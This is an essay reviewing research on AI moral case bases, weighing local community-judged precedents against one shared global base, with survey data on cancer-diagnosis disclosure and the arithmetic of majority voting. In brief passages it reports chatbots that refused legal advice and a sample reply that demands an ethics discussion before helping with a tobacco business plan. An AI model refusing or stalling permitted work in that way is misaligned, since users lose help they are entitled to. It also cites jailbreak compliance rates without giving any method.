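# Local moral case bases or one shared global base for AI

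## What a moral case base is and how one can be divided

A moral case base, which some researchers call a case repository, is a searchable collection of situations that people have already judged. An AI system can consult it when a new question resembles an old one. Each case pairs a situation or a user's request with a judgment on how an AI should respond. The idea draws on common law, in which courts decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, and on casuistry, an old approach to ethics that starts from the circumstances of particular cases instead of a general theory.

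Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have users in most countries, and those users disagree about many things. Anyone who guides such an assistant with judged cases must therefore decide whose judgments apply to which users. Each community could have a local base, judged by its own members and applied only to them. Or one shared base could apply to every user, whoever judged its cases. Various mixtures of the two are also possible.

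### Why cases as well as principles

The companies behind the leading assistants steer them largely with written documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and compares clear rules with cultivated judgment. Rules are predictable and breaches are easy to spot, but nobody can write rules for every situation. Judgment adapts better but is less predictable. Anthropic mostly chose judgment and added a few fixed prohibitions.

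Researchers who favor cases think this leaves a gap, because a word like "harmless" or "fair" doesn't specify how to apply it in a particular case. A University of Washington team that has done much of the work on case bases for AI asks on its project page what "harmless" should mean for a chatbot in online therapy. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model given the principle of fairness in words with a model given a set of fair decisions. The first relies on whatever its training data associated with "fair", while the second can extrapolate from examples that its makers chose and can inspect, so its behavior should be easier to predict. Caputo grants that a model needs some prior concept of fairness to interpret the examples, so the gain in predictability is a matter of degree.

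Asking people to judge cases may also produce more agreement than asking them to ratify a list of values, because people can often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

The experimental support is suggestive at best. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave three open language models either a long list of safety rules or a short general instruction with illustrative cases. In every comparison, the models complied with harmful requests less often with the cases than with the long rules, including under jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Under one type of jailbreak, LLaMA-3-70B complied 39% of the time with cases and 51% with the long rules. But it also complied 39% of the time with no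 safety instructions, and on the smaller LLaMA model both kinds of instruction did much worse than none. The comparison also changed both the length of the rules and the presence of cases, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the cases, which no community had judged.

Hardly anyone in this literature wants to drop written principles. The Washington team presents cases as a supplement to them and suggests that a body of precedents might help people write a better constitution.

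### Building a case base in four steps

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for assembling a case base and tries most of it on requests for legal advice. Legal advice is a reasonable place to start because a chatbot can do harm either by answering badly or by refusing to answer, and which is worse depends on the facts.

They began with 33 seed cases. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people post their legal troubles, and others came from case law and case studies that an attorney on the team knew. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company has millions of American users, sells their data and runs ads. In another, someone has let an acquaintance stay in their apartment as a favor, and the guest now refuses to leave and has hit them.

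The next step was to find out which facts matter. In August 2023 the team ran six online workshops with 20 legal experts, all from the United States or Britain, in groups of three or four. The experts saw the seed cases alongside five templates for an AI's reply:

- a warning that the request violates the content policy
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
- a general answer without specific facts
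- a detailed answer that cites specific facts, such as the privacy statutes that may apply
- a follow-up question

Experts were to call a template appropriate if they had no concerns about a member of the public reading that kind of answer. The researchers mainly wanted the experts' reasons. For the mobile game, the experts wanted to know where it operated, whether children played it, what kind of data the company sold and whether the advertisers also collected data. Feng and colleagues call such facts key dimensions, and reported on a project poster that the workshops yielded 28 of them.

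In the third step, a language model, GPT-4, wrote variants of the seed cases. It received a seed case, one dimension to vary and the number of variants to write. For the mobile game case and the dimension of advertisers' data practices, it wrote three versions: one in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they collect it and share it with the company. This method takes little effort and produces cases that closely resemble the seed case but differ in one relevant respect. Some combinations of case and dimension produce nonsense, so people have to check the output.

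In the last step, members of the public judge the cases. A crowd worker sees a case with five replies, one per template, and rates each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Workers can also edit the generated cases. Feng and colleagues published this step as a design, without ratings, and had not settled how many judgments would be enough. The experts who supply the dimensions could easily come from different places than the crowd workers who judge the cases.

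AI companies have meanwhile decided for themselves whether chatbots should give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) covers 23 chatbot models dating from 2023 onward. Early models were trained to avoid legal advice, while popular recent ones refuse less and try harder to help. The paper attributes this change to internal decisions at the companies. Attorneys who read a sample of the transcripts faulted the chatbots for, among other things, failing to ask for relevant facts, which the fifth template is meant to elicit.

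### How stored cases decide a new one

A case base needs a procedure for using old judgments to make new ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a three-stage procedure and tested it on deciding whether to keep or remove Reddit comments and on rating how toxic social media posts are.

The first stage, retrieval, finds the stored cases most similar to the new one. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and ranks the stored cases by their distance from the new one. Chen and Zhang used the nearest 15.

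Similarly worded cases may not be relevant, so the second stage is selection. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A case doesn't apply if it differs in some critical respect, so that the argument for the old decision would not hold in the new case. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case. The language model judges each case separately, and nobody has to write down a reason.

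The procedure decides each new case by a vote among the selected precedents. The most common verdict wins, and the precedent nearest to the new case breaks a tie. If the selection stage rejects every retrieved case, the procedure treats them all as tied with no votes, so the nearest one still determines the verdict. This is tolerable for moderating comments but looks worse for moral questions, where it is useful to know that no precedent applies and a system should probably act on that.

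In four of five groups, decisions made with this procedure matched the group's own past judgments significantly more often than decisions made from written guidelines did. An assistant that writes free text would also have to turn a verdict such as "give a general answer" into a reply, a step the Washington team still lists as future work.

Everything so far assumes that the selected precedents are binding. A binding precedent is a past case that the decision-maker must follow even when they disagree with it, while a persuasive precedent may inform the decision without settling it. In real courts even binding precedent has limits, since a supreme court can overrule itself. To compare the two, Chen and Zhang had human participants select precedents and then give a final decision of their own that could ignore them. In the four groups where the vote had beaten the guidelines, these free decisions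 were not significantly better than the guidelines. So the gain seems to have come from making people follow the cases they had picked as relevant, and merely showing them the cases did little.

The fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, showed the opposite pattern. On this forum, where people ask strangers to judge their behavior in personal conflicts, free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 percentage points, while the binding vote showed no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's tolerance for ambiguous comments explains the odd result. The samples were small, with one forum contributing a single batch of ten comments, and Chen and Zhang ran this comparison only with people because the precedents would not all fit in a language model's prompt. The results are weak evidence for making moral cases binding, but they show that the choice between binding and free decisions can change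 the outcome.

### Where the idea stands in 2026

No developer has publicly described a deployed assistant that looks up community-judged cases before it answers. Caputo (2025) wrote in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. The text posted in 2026, most of which dates from 2024, repeats the statement.

The closest thing to a moral case base in a working product is probably OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares its role to that of a written constitution together with case law. The Spec includes short sample requests, usually with one compliant and one non-compliant reply. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the non-compliant reply says the ethics must be discussed first. OpenAI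 deliberately keeps these examples few and uses them to clarify the principles. The company supplies the examples, and no retrieval step matches them to a user's question.

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses discussion of cases to help communities write their own policies, so the cases inform the rules rather than supplement them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) mentions case repositories in a survey of how law could guide AI systems. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that each AI company set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. The court would take hard cases that users flag and publish reasoned rulings. The company would train new models on these rulings and keep them as a live collection for models to consult. The paper notes that AI companies already write many hard cases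 for training, so the court would add public reasons and a lasting record, but by default its judges would still be company employees.

### A request that two communities judge differently

To illustrate the problem of division, suppose a woman tells an assistant that her elderly father has terminal cancer and doesn't know it. The family has the hospital's letter. She asks the assistant to rewrite it in simple language without the diagnosis, so that her father will think he is recovering from an infection.

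Suppose people in community A have judged several similar requests and think the assistant should help. They believe the family should receive such news first and bear it for the patient, and that forcing it on a dying man is cruel. People in community B have also judged similar requests, but they think the assistant should decline to write the false letter and instead offer to help the daughter tell her father, because they believe a person's illness is his own business before anyone else's.

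Each community's judgment depends on the details of the case. The key dimensions might include whether the father has asked to know, whether he faces a choice about treatment, and whether the family wants silence or an outright lie. The two communities may agree on some variants. For example, if the daughter wants to hide the illness so that her father will sign over his house, both could well tell the assistant to refuse.

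When the original request goes through retrieval, selection and the vote, five stored cases might survive selection, three from community A ("help") and two from community B ("decline"). If all five bind, the assistant helps by three votes to two, even if the daughter and her father live in community B. Two more "decline" cases from B would reverse the verdict in both communities, even though nobody had changed their mind.

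### Three questions inside "local or global"

A case base can be local in some respects and global in others, depending on who judges the cases, where they are stored, and which of them bind a given user.

The judges could be a community's own members, outside experts, a representative sample of the public or a company's staff. The University of Washington team would choose them to suit the product, using a representative sample of the general public for a publicly available model and a specific community for a private one. This leaves unclear who should judge for a public model whose public includes both communities A and B.

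How cases are stored is mostly a technical detail, provided that each case includes its provenance, a record of who judged it, where and when. Software can then filter one big collection by community whenever a question comes in, which leads to the same verdict as keeping separate collections. Without provenance, no one can reliably separate the judgments again after they are pooled.

Chen and Zhang in effect worked this way in their toxicity task. They took an existing dataset of rated posts that included information about each rater, and split the ratings by whether the rater had often seen toxic content online and whether they had been a target of it. Each group's average rating then served as the right answer for that group, so a single dataset supplied different precedents to different people. The groups weren't geographic, but the same filter would work for countries or languages.

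The question of which cases bind a user matters most morally, because it determines what the daughter in community B gets. Kolt and colleagues face the same problem with law. They suggest that an AI system could query a separate, regularly updated knowledge base for each jurisdiction, but they note that someone must first have the authority to decide which jurisdiction applies. That could be a legislature, a court, the developer or the user.

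The table shows how some combinations would treat the daughter's request if she and her father live in community B. It uses the five precedents above where they apply.

| Design | Who judges | Where the cases are stored | What binds in community B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate local bases | Each community | One collection per community | B's cases | Decline |
| Shared base, mixed judges | Both communities | One collection | All cases | Help, by three votes to two |
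| Shared base, judges from A | Community A | One collection | All cases | Help |
| One labeled store, local force | Both communities | One collection with provenance | B's cases, with A's as persuasive | Decline |
| Central panel, local rulings | One panel, ruling separately for each community | One collection | The panel's rulings for B | Depends on how well the panel understands B |

The labeled store gives the daughter the same verdict as separate local bases, but it also lets the assistant draw on other communities' cases. Community A's cases might include judgments on how to talk to a dying parent who asks no questions, a situation that nobody in B has judged. As persuasive precedents, they can shape the help the assistant offers her without overriding B's verdict on the letter. The central panel is the opposite combination, because its rulings differ from place to place but nobody in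 those places made them. Someone who asks for "local" rules might be content with that, or might have wanted local people to make the rules.

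## Cultural fit: the argument for local case bases

The argument for giving community B its own case base has four premises:

1. Communities judge the same case differently.
2. Some of these differences are legitimate, meaning that neither community is making a mistake.
3. An AI should follow the judgment of the community it serves.
4. Local cases capture that judgment better than written rules do, and better than cases from elsewhere.

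The argument needs all of these premises. If the second were false, a local base would only preserve a community's mistakes. If the fourth were false, a company could write a short guideline for each country instead of collecting cases.

### Do communities judge the same case differently?

Medical researchers have studied a case much like the invented request about the father with cancer. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 or older at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient whose cancer has spread and can't be cured, and asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support. Interviewers shared the ethnic background of the people they interviewed. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with each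 statement.

| Statement | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family, so the disagreement was about whether the patient should know too. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or the other factors in the analysis.

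The percentages differ a great deal, but a case base that stores one verdict per case would capture less of the difference. On the diagnosis, most people in three of the four groups wanted the doctor to tell the patient, and the Korean Americans split almost evenly. If an assistant applied the whole sample's majority verdict, "tell", to everyone, about 72% of respondents would agree with it. Giving each group its own majority verdict would raise agreement only to about 73%. On the prognosis, the same change raises agreement from 54% to 62% overall, and from 35% to 65% among Korean Americans. So a local verdict can matter a lot to a group on one question and very little on another.

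Later surveys also suggest that the disagreement depends on the details of the case. In a 2026 study from Saudi Arabia, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, 90.5% of participants wanted doctors to tell patients they had cancer, close to the European Americans' 87%. But only 36% of patients and 25% of the general public wanted doctors to disclose a poor prognosis. A rule such as "Saudi patients prefer not to know" would misrepresent their views on diagnosis, while a set of cases that varied what the doctor reveals could record both judgments.

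Judgments also change with time and place. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2020) report that in a 2016 nationwide survey, 87% to 92% of South Koreans aged 20 to 70 would want to know if they were dying, depending on the illness. The survey asked about illnesses other than cancer and about the respondent's own prognosis, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those from Los Angeles. Still, the judgments of elderly Korean Americans in 1995 shouldn't determine what an assistant does in Seoul today. Even within the Los Angeles sample, 83% of the Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favored telling the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the other Mexican Americans.

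Most of the American research on this question uses hypothetical patients. *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, a 2025 review, found that none of the studies of Korean Americans it covered examined real clinical encounters. People who judge cases for an AI would also be answering hypothetical questions, and might answer differently if they were deciding for their own parent.

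Most of the global evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. It grouped countries by average preferences into three broad clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old, and those in the Southern cluster, which includes most of Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. These clusters are too coarse to define communities for a case base, since the Eastern one includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia. The respondents were volunteers, many of them young, male and college-educated, and each scenario forced a choice between two certain outcomes.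 Country averages also hide how much people within a country disagree.

The first premise is true, but the cultural differences it describes vary so much in size from case to case that they can't justify separate bases for every question.

### Difference or mistake

Sometimes two communities reach different verdicts because they disagree about the facts, and then at least one of them is wrong. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia*, a 2023 review, reports that families who hide a diagnosis often believe the news would cause distress and might hasten death. It also cites evidence that learning the diagnosis might not reduce a patient's quality of life. *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor*, a study of 12,327 breast cancer patients in Shanghai, links knowing the diagnosis to better survival. Knowing may not be the cause, since families may be more willing to tell patients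 with good prospects, and neither finding shows how the news affects a dying patient who can't be helped. But if people in community A would change their verdict after seeing such evidence, a local base would be storing a factual belief that may be false.

Part of the disagreement would probably remain no matter how much evidence there was. Blackhall and colleagues describe a family-centered model, in which relatives alone hear the bad news and make the hard decisions. People who hold to this model may value family harmony above individual independence. The paper cites an Italian oncologist who reports a similar attitude in Italy, where many think autonomy isolates and burdens a very sick person.

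A defender of the second premise can say that both communities are trying to do right by the patient and that no further fact would show either to be wrong. The defender doesn't have to hold that all moral opinions are equally good. They can agree that deceiving the father to get his house is wrong everywhere, and ask only that communities be free to differ on how families handle bad news.

The history of American medicine is a problem for this defense. In a 1961 survey, 90% of doctors said they did not tell patients that they had cancer. In a repeat of the survey in 1979, 97% said they did. Blackhall and colleagues note that most of the literature treats this change as progress from paternalism to respect. If the doctors of 1961 were making a mistake, anyone who makes this defense has to explain why a community that does the same thing today is merely different.

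One possible answer is that the old practice may have been less wrong when medicine could do less, because a patient who can choose among treatments has more use for the diagnosis than one who has no options. On this view, the important distinction is between treatable and untreatable patients, and it applies in every country.

A better answer, I think many defenders of local bases would say, is that the doctors were ignoring their own patients.

 

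*The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* summarizes three surveys between 1948 and 1962 in which 60% to 64% of American adults said that a person with cancer should know they have it. Doctors who withheld the diagnosis were going against what most of the public wanted. Doctors would not be repeating that mistake if they stayed silent in a community whose patients really do prefer not to be told.

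Reasons are therefore worth storing along with verdicts. The verdict "help with the letter" is the same whether the judge thinks the truth would kill the father or thinks the family should bear it for him. If judges give their reasons, someone can check the factual ones and ask the judges to reconsider the case when a belief turns out to be false. Chen and Zhang's procedure stores only decisions, so it doesn't allow this.

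### Following the community or asking the person

The main reason to accept the third premise is that people in community B will live with the consequences of what an assistant does there, and a company's staff in another country have no obvious authority to overrule them on how to treat the dying. On this reasoning, B has the right to decide whether or not it decides well.

A rival premise, however, is that the assistant should follow the individual. Blackhall and colleagues take this side, writing that nobody can reliably predict one person's attitude from their ethnic group and that they did not set out to show that Korean Americans and European Americans need separate moral rules. They advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to hear the news and make the decisions or would rather leave both to their family, and to respect either answer. In their view, forcing autonomy on a patient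 who doesn't want it may be another form of "doctor knows best".

Their numbers support the advice. A rule of not telling Korean Americans their diagnosis would suit 53% of those in the sample, while asking each person could suit nearly everyone. Common beliefs about a group can also be wrong. In a 2004 survey from Leicestershire in England, *Information needs of Asian and White British cancer patients and their families*, 92.6% of Asian patients wanted to know if they had cancer, although clinicians commonly thought they would not. *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness*, a small survey of older Korean immigrants in New York, found that most thought doctors should tell patients, and it also warns against stereotypes.

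Asking works less well when the decision affects someone outside the conversation. An assistant can ask the daughter whether her father has ever said what he would want, but it can't ask him, and her own preference doesn't settle the matter. Here the community's judgment is a useful estimate of what a man like her father would accept.

The quality of the estimate depends on who made the judgments. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, cite a meta-analysis of Chinese studies in which about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of family members chose to conceal it. The 50% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 33% to 67%, but the gap is wide. They also cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which about 70% supported telling patients directly, but 72% left the decision to the family in practice.

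Someone could therefore build three local Chinese case bases that disagree. One drawn from patients' views would mostly favor telling the patient, one drawn from relatives' views would be divided, and one drawn from hospital practice would leave the decision to the family. The gap is smaller in South Korea but in the same direction. Oh and colleagues found that 87% of the public would want to know about their own terminal dementia, and 79% would want a relative in that position to know.

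The third premise is most convincing as a default when the assistant can't consult the person affected and the judges include people in that person's position. It is weaker when the user is deciding only for themselves or belongs to a minority that rejects the community's usual verdict.

### Do local cases work better than rules?

The most direct evidence for the fourth premise comes from an experiment by Chen and Zhang that compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole. Another 60 came from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and formed two groups of toxicity raters. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had also been targeted by them.

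Each participant judged a batch of ten items, using either guidelines or past cases. The language model GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was what the community's moderators had done, and for toxicity it was the group's average rating. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with binding precedents than with guidelines.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
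|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Raters who had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains from a small experiment. The exception raises doubts about using the method on moral questions, because r/AmItheAsshole is the only one of the three forums devoted to them. But participants were deciding which comments to keep, not judging the conflicts themselves, so we may learn little about moral cases from the result.

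The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. The Reddit participants regularly visited the forums they judged, but belonging to the community and reading its past decisions were apparently not enough for them to reproduce those decisions. Some may have disagreed with their moderators, in which case the binding vote reflected the moderators' judgment better than the community's.

Above all, Chen and Zhang did not compare local cases with shared ones. Each group used only its own past cases, never a pooled base or another group's cases. On Reddit, the guidelines and cases came from the same community, so the results show only that cases beat rules. In the toxicity task, both groups of raters received the same list of rules but their own group's past ratings, so the gain could come from using cases, using local material, or both.

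A pooled base might do little harm on Reddit. Comments about a pandemic resemble each other, so retrieval would often find cases from the right forum even without data on where they came from. But the toxicity groups rated the same kinds of posts by different standards. A pooled search would return both groups' ratings, and the larger group could outvote the smaller. The request for the false letter looks more like the toxicity example.

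Researchers could use the toxicity data for a fair test of whether local cases work better than foreign ones. They could keep the posts and the procedure the same and draw precedents from a rater's own group, from the other group, or from both. They would also need to keep the number of stored cases equal, since a pooled base would otherwise have the advantage of size. Until someone runs this comparison, the claim that local cases work better rests on the plausible idea that people's own past judgments predict their future ones.

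### Does a local language bring local judgment?

A developer might hope to do without a local case base. Language models are trained on a lot of Chinese, Arabic and Spanish text, so a user who writes in one of these languages might already get an answer that fits its speakers.

Changing the language changes the verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. To find out why, the researchers separately varied the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.5.

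This matters for a local user because someone who writes in Chinese may receive a Chinese answer that the model reached by reasoning in English. Two of the models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to.

A verdict that changes with the language isn't necessarily closer to local judgment, either. In the Chinese dilemmas, human judges found the narrator at fault half the time, and the models did so only about 30% of the time. Most models were even more lenient when they worked in Chinese, which took them further from the human rate. Bilingual people also sometimes judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language, as Li and colleagues note, without having joined another community.

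Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested more broadly whether the language of a prompt supplies local judgment, using 13 open models and six languages. The models agreed best with Chinese annotators when prompted in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. On another set of dilemmas, where speakers of each language supplied the judgments for that language, the models matched people best in English and worst in Hindi.

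The researchers also examined the reasoning of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B. In five of the six languages, it relied most on utilitarian arguments, which judge an action by its consequences. In Hindi, it put more emphasis on duty. Another language model classified these arguments, and its labels agreed fairly well with an expert's on a sample of 40. Farid and colleagues conclude that language changes a model's judgments but does not make its underlying moral reasoning local to the same extent.

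More elaborate prompting has had mixed results. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted English dilemmas to five other languages and their cultures. In the Korean version, for example, they replaced Amazon with a Korean technology company. They then had three small models choose relevant moral considerations from a list of 37 and reason about them in the user's language. Averaged over three benchmarks, this raised one model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the other two by 0.5 and 3.5. Additional training raised all three models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

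Even those gains don't show that the models learned local judgments. Each dilemma in the main benchmark describes a character with particular values, and the right answer is the one that fits those values. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can apply values stated in the dilemma, not whether it knows what people in Korea or Malaysia would decide.

These studies support the fourth premise to the extent that they rule out the simplest substitute for local cases. They don't show that a local base would do better, because none of them tested models that had been given local cases. They also use language as a proxy for culture, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. The Mexican Americans in Los Angeles all chose to answer in Spanish, yet 41% said the patient should decide about life support and 45% said the family should.

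## Dominant norms: the main risk of one shared base

Neither using a local language nor more elaborate prompting reliably produces local judgment, so a company that wants it will probably need cases from each community. The company could put them all in one shared base, which is simpler to run and avoids having to decide which community a user belongs to. The main risk is that most of the cases come from one population, whose judgments then bind everyone else. This can happen unintentionally, through ordinary choices about where to find cases and whom to ask.

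### Where the cases and judges come from

Feng and colleagues' legal pilot shows how one country's norms could come to dominate a shared base. Many of the seed cases came from an English-language forum, and in all three of GPT-4's variants of the mobile game case, the company still has a nationwide American market. Because the method changes one fact and keeps the others, a base built from American seed cases will stay American unless someone decides to vary the country.

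The American and British experts asked where the game operated because they wanted to know whether it was in states with a privacy law. The researchers' sample of a detailed reply cites two American laws, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act.

Experts also influence which distinctions the base can include, because they supply the key dimensions. Suppose only people from community A had prepared the cases about hidden diagnoses. They might never ask whether the hospital addressed its letter to the father or to the family. This could matter a lot to people in B, who think his illness is his own business. If no case mentions the addressee, raters from B can't take it into account in their verdicts.

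The plan assigns cases at random to the crowd workers who judge the replies, lets them take on more cases for more pay, and sets no targets for where they live. A representative sample, which the Washington team prefers for public models, would be fairer but wouldn't remove the problem. If a tenth of the public lives in B, only a tenth of the judgments in a perfectly representative sample would come from B.

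Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, noting that case law is mainly a Western practice and that they want future workshops to include experts on non-Western legal frameworks. Their description is slightly imprecise, since France and Germany rely mainly on legal codes, while India and Nigeria inherited case law from British rule. Still, deciding by precedent may itself favor people who are used to arguing that way, and more diverse raters wouldn't fix that problem.

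A pilot about legal advice has to start in some jurisdiction, so these choices were reasonable. They would become a problem if a company expanded the base for worldwide use but kept the same sources.

### The language of the cases

A shared base may retrieve cases unevenly even if it holds cases from everywhere. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested for uneven retrieval using factual questions and Wikipedia passages in 13 languages. For each question, a search program fetched 50 passages and a second program, called a reranker, kept the five it ranked highest. With one widely used reranker, most of the five were in English or in the language of the question. (The paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another.) *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the search step, which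 favored the language of the question and languages with a lot of available text.

This bias can help or hurt a small community. If the daughter in B writes in B's own language, the search will probably return more of B's cases than their share of the base would predict. If she writes in English, or if B's language has little text online, the bias works against her community. A team could translate every case into English before storing it, which should remove most of the bias but might lose some of the meaning.

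Language also affects how a model uses the cases it retrieves. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models only relevant documents and measured how accurately the models cited them. Accuracy was 8% to 9% lower for Spanish and French documents than for English ones, and the drop was larger for languages with less training text. The same bias might affect a model that reads the cases as persuasive precedents and then writes a free answer, but a strict vote avoids it because every selected case counts once.

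### What a vote does to a minority

In a hypothetical version of the daughter's request for a false letter, every case from A has the verdict "help" and every case from B has the verdict "decline". B supplied 10% of the cases, and all the cases in the base resemble the request equally well. The system therefore retrieves 15 cases effectively at random, and the selection stage keeps them all.

The number of B's cases among the 15 then follows a binomial distribution. The chance of drawing exactly k of them is C(15, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 15. On average B supplies 1.5 cases. It needs eight for a majority, and the chance of drawing eight or more is about 3 in 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

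| B's share of the cases | B's average number among 15 | Chance that B has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.003% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 40% | 6 | 21% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 50% |

Collecting more cases doesn't help B unless B's share of the cases goes up. The vote also exaggerates differences in numbers, so the verdict of a community with 40% of the cases wins only about a fifth of the time.

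The exaggeration depends on how many cases the system consults. Chen and Zhang tried between 1 and 15 and found no consistent best number. They advise against using very few cases, because accuracy became unpredictable with so few, and in one group it was still improving at ten. In a pooled base, though, the minority gets its verdict less often as the system consults more cases. If B has 10% of the cases, it gets its verdict 10% of the time when the system consults only the nearest case, 2.8% with three cases, 0.9% with five and 0.003% with 15.

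Members of real communities disagree with one another. Suppose that each case carries one judge's verdict, and that 70% of judges in A say "help" while 70% in B say "decline". If B still supplies 10% of the cases in the pooled base, 34% of all verdicts are "decline", most of them from dissenters in A, and "decline" wins about 10% of the time. With separate bases, each community's usual verdict would win about 95% of the time. Pooling lowers that to about 90% for A and 10% for B, so A might hardly notice the change, while B would usually get a verdict that most of its members reject.

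With five reply templates to choose from, a united minority could sometimes win because the majority had split its votes. The arithmetic also works the same way whichever norms dominate. If B had supplied 90% of the cases, families in A would get the refusal just as reliably.

### Quotas, weights and filters

A company that noticed this could try to repair the shared base in several ways. The table shows what each repair would do in the simplest version of the example, where each community is unanimous and B has 10% of the cases.

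| Repair | User in B gets "decline" | User in A gets "help" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| Quota: seven cases from each community | 10% | 90% |
| Weighting: each of B's cases counts nine times | 45% | 55% |
| Filter by the user's community after retrieving 15 cases | 79% | nearly 100% |
| Filter by the user's community before retrieving | 100% | 100% |

The quota does little to help B, because it produces a seven-to-seven tie and the nearest case breaks ties in Chen and Zhang's procedure. Since A has nine times as many cases, the nearest one comes from A 90% of the time. With more communities, the 15 places soon run out. If a community C agrees with A, B loses by ten to five. A quota can also bring in poor matches when a community has judged few similar situations. The selection stage may then reject them, which undoes the quota.

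Quotas look more useful when the cases are only persuasive. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested forced equal exposure in systems where a language model reads retrieved documents before answering. The demographic balance of the answers closely followed that of the retrieved documents. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024), an earlier paper with almost the same title, tested fairer ranking across seven tasks. It found an overall trade-off between fairness and quality, although the fairer systems often kept most of the quality and sometimes outperformed standard ones.

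Wang and colleagues also use a kind of quota, keeping up to five passages per language. They then retrain the reranker to prefer passages that lead to correct answers. This second step seems hard to copy for moral cases. A factual question has an answer to check against, but in the daughter's case, which answer is correct already depends on whose judgment should count.

Weighting makes the two communities' cases count equally in total. B wins whenever at least two of the 15 cases are its own, which happens 45% of the time. Users in A get verdicts from the same vote, so almost half of them would now receive B's answer. Each answer depends largely on which cases the search happens to return, so two neighbors who word the same request differently could get opposite replies. Weighting also makes one careless judgment from B count as much as nine judgments from A.

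Filtering cases by origin gives each user their own community's verdict if the filter runs before retrieval. If the system first retrieves 15 cases and then discards those from other communities, it has no cases from B left about 21% of the time.

Filtering requires the company to find out which community the user belongs to, and it leaves B with only a tenth of the cases to draw on. Of these repairs, only filtering reliably protects a minority's verdict, but it does this by giving up the main idea of a shared base, since A's cases no longer bind anyone in B.

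A developer could instead skip retrieval and train a model on cases from many countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tried something similar in *Aligned but Flattened*. They trained six small open models on real people's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and asked the models to answer as particular people from 14 countries. Training improved the match with real answers by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

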